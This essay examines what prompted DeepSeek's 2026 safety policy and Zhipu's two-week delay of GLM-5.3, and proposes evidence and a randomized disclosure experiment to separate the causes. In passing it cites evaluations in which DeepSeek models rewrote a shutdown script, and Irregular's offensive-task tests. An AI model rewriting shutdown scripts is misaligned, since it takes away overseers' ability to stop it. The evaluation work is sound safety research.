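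### Why the order of events doesn't show cause

*DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026) dates Concordia AI's critical report on V4 Pro to 25 November, eight days before the policy. ChinaTechNews mentions this sequence but not that DeepSeek had commissioned the report. The omission matters because a company that pays for a test of its model's systemic risks has decided to look into them before it knows the result. The policy could easily have been part of the same plan as the test, rather than a response to the report.

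Eight days is also very little time to set up a committee and agree on a 12-page policy, though DeepSeek may have learned of some results earlier. The tiers don't fit the finding very well. Concordia AI judged V4 Pro's dangerous abilities weaker than those of the best open-weight models in every area it tested, so the August version would probably have counted as L1. But Concordia AI warned that weaker dangerous abilities don't necessarily mean a lower risk in use. The requirement to test without guardrails fits better, but any developer that thought seriously about open weights would have included it.

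Concordia AI may still have influenced the policy in another way. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red lines from a risk framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

DeepSeek had other reasons to act. In December 2024 it signed Chinese industry commitments on AI safety, which a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) compares with those that companies had made in Seoul. In September 2025 it published tests of its own models in *Nature* and reported that open-source systems were particularly vulnerable to attack, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025). It had also reportedly completed an evaluation of more extreme risks, which it kept private. *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* (Chang and Hsiao) connects that evaluation with pressure from regulators.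 *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* (Chow) notes that an earlier disclosure came as Beijing was tightening its oversight.

刘 reports that rivals also acted in the weeks before the policy came out. OpenAI said it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January.

Any of these could have been enough, and I doubt the November report was the main cause. Whatever the cause, we can infer little about developers that never cooperate from one that commissions an evaluation.

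### Zhipu's two-week delay

Zhipu (Z.ai) is closer to an uncooperative developer. Its two-week delay of GLM-5.3 for safety testing came before CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular published their findings, so those reports can't have caused it. The American and British tests of GLM-5.2 in July might have contributed, but CAISI had called that model's safeguards mixed, which would hardly force a company to stop.

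It's also unclear what the delay achieved, since the model still refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. AsiaOne reports that Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings. An analyst at the research firm Omdia expected China's leading labs to introduce corrective measures.

Irregular could check this by giving Zhipu's next model the same 13 attack scenarios and counting refusals. The scenarios would have to stay the same for the results to be directly comparable. For example, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but that can't be compared directly with GLM-5.3's three of 13 because the tests weren't identical.

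### Evidence that could separate the causes

A developer rarely explains why it changed something, and has reasons to give a flattering account if it does. An evaluator can still look for signs that one explanation predicts and the others don't:

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The outside report | The developer repairs the reported failures more than similar unreported ones, or asks for the test cases |
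| Regulators | Competitors under the same regulator change at about the same time, whether or not anyone tested them |
| Customers | The change comes after lost contracts, or reaches paying customers first |
| The developer's own tests | Dated internal results from before the report, and repairs to flaws that no outsider had found |
| Rivals' example | Similar policies from several companies within weeks, in different countries |

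More than one of these can be true. A regulator may act, or a customer may leave, after reading the outside report, so a change prompted by either could still be an effect of disclosure.

The British group decides what to disclose, so it can test the effect of disclosure instead of only looking for signs of it. Suppose it picks 20 of its 40 failing requests at random, sends them to Zhipu in January and tells Zhipu that it is withholding the other 20. In May the new version refuses 16 of the disclosed requests and 8 of the withheld ones. New rules, lost customers, Zhipu's own tests and luck would affect both halves about equally. If disclosure made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would appear only about 2% of the time.

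The experiment would show that Zhipu had used the report, even if Zhipu never wrote back. But it doesn't measure the effect of telling the public, and the gap could also mean that Zhipu had only taught the model to refuse those 20 sentences. The group could check for this by testing new, similar requests. The method is suitable only for failures that do little harm while the group waits, such as insults that anyone could get from the model anyway. Leaving the takeover vulnerability out of a report to see whether Zhipu found it unaided would be indefensible.

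Outsiders can also check whether DeepSeek's policy changes anything, whatever prompted it. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a scoring exercise by the research centre Stanford CRFM, gave the company 0 for disclosing how it acquired its training data. DeepSeek now promises that every model card will describe that data. Stanford can score the next model on the same disclosure, and Concordia AI or Fangcun can test how often that model rewrites a shutdown script.
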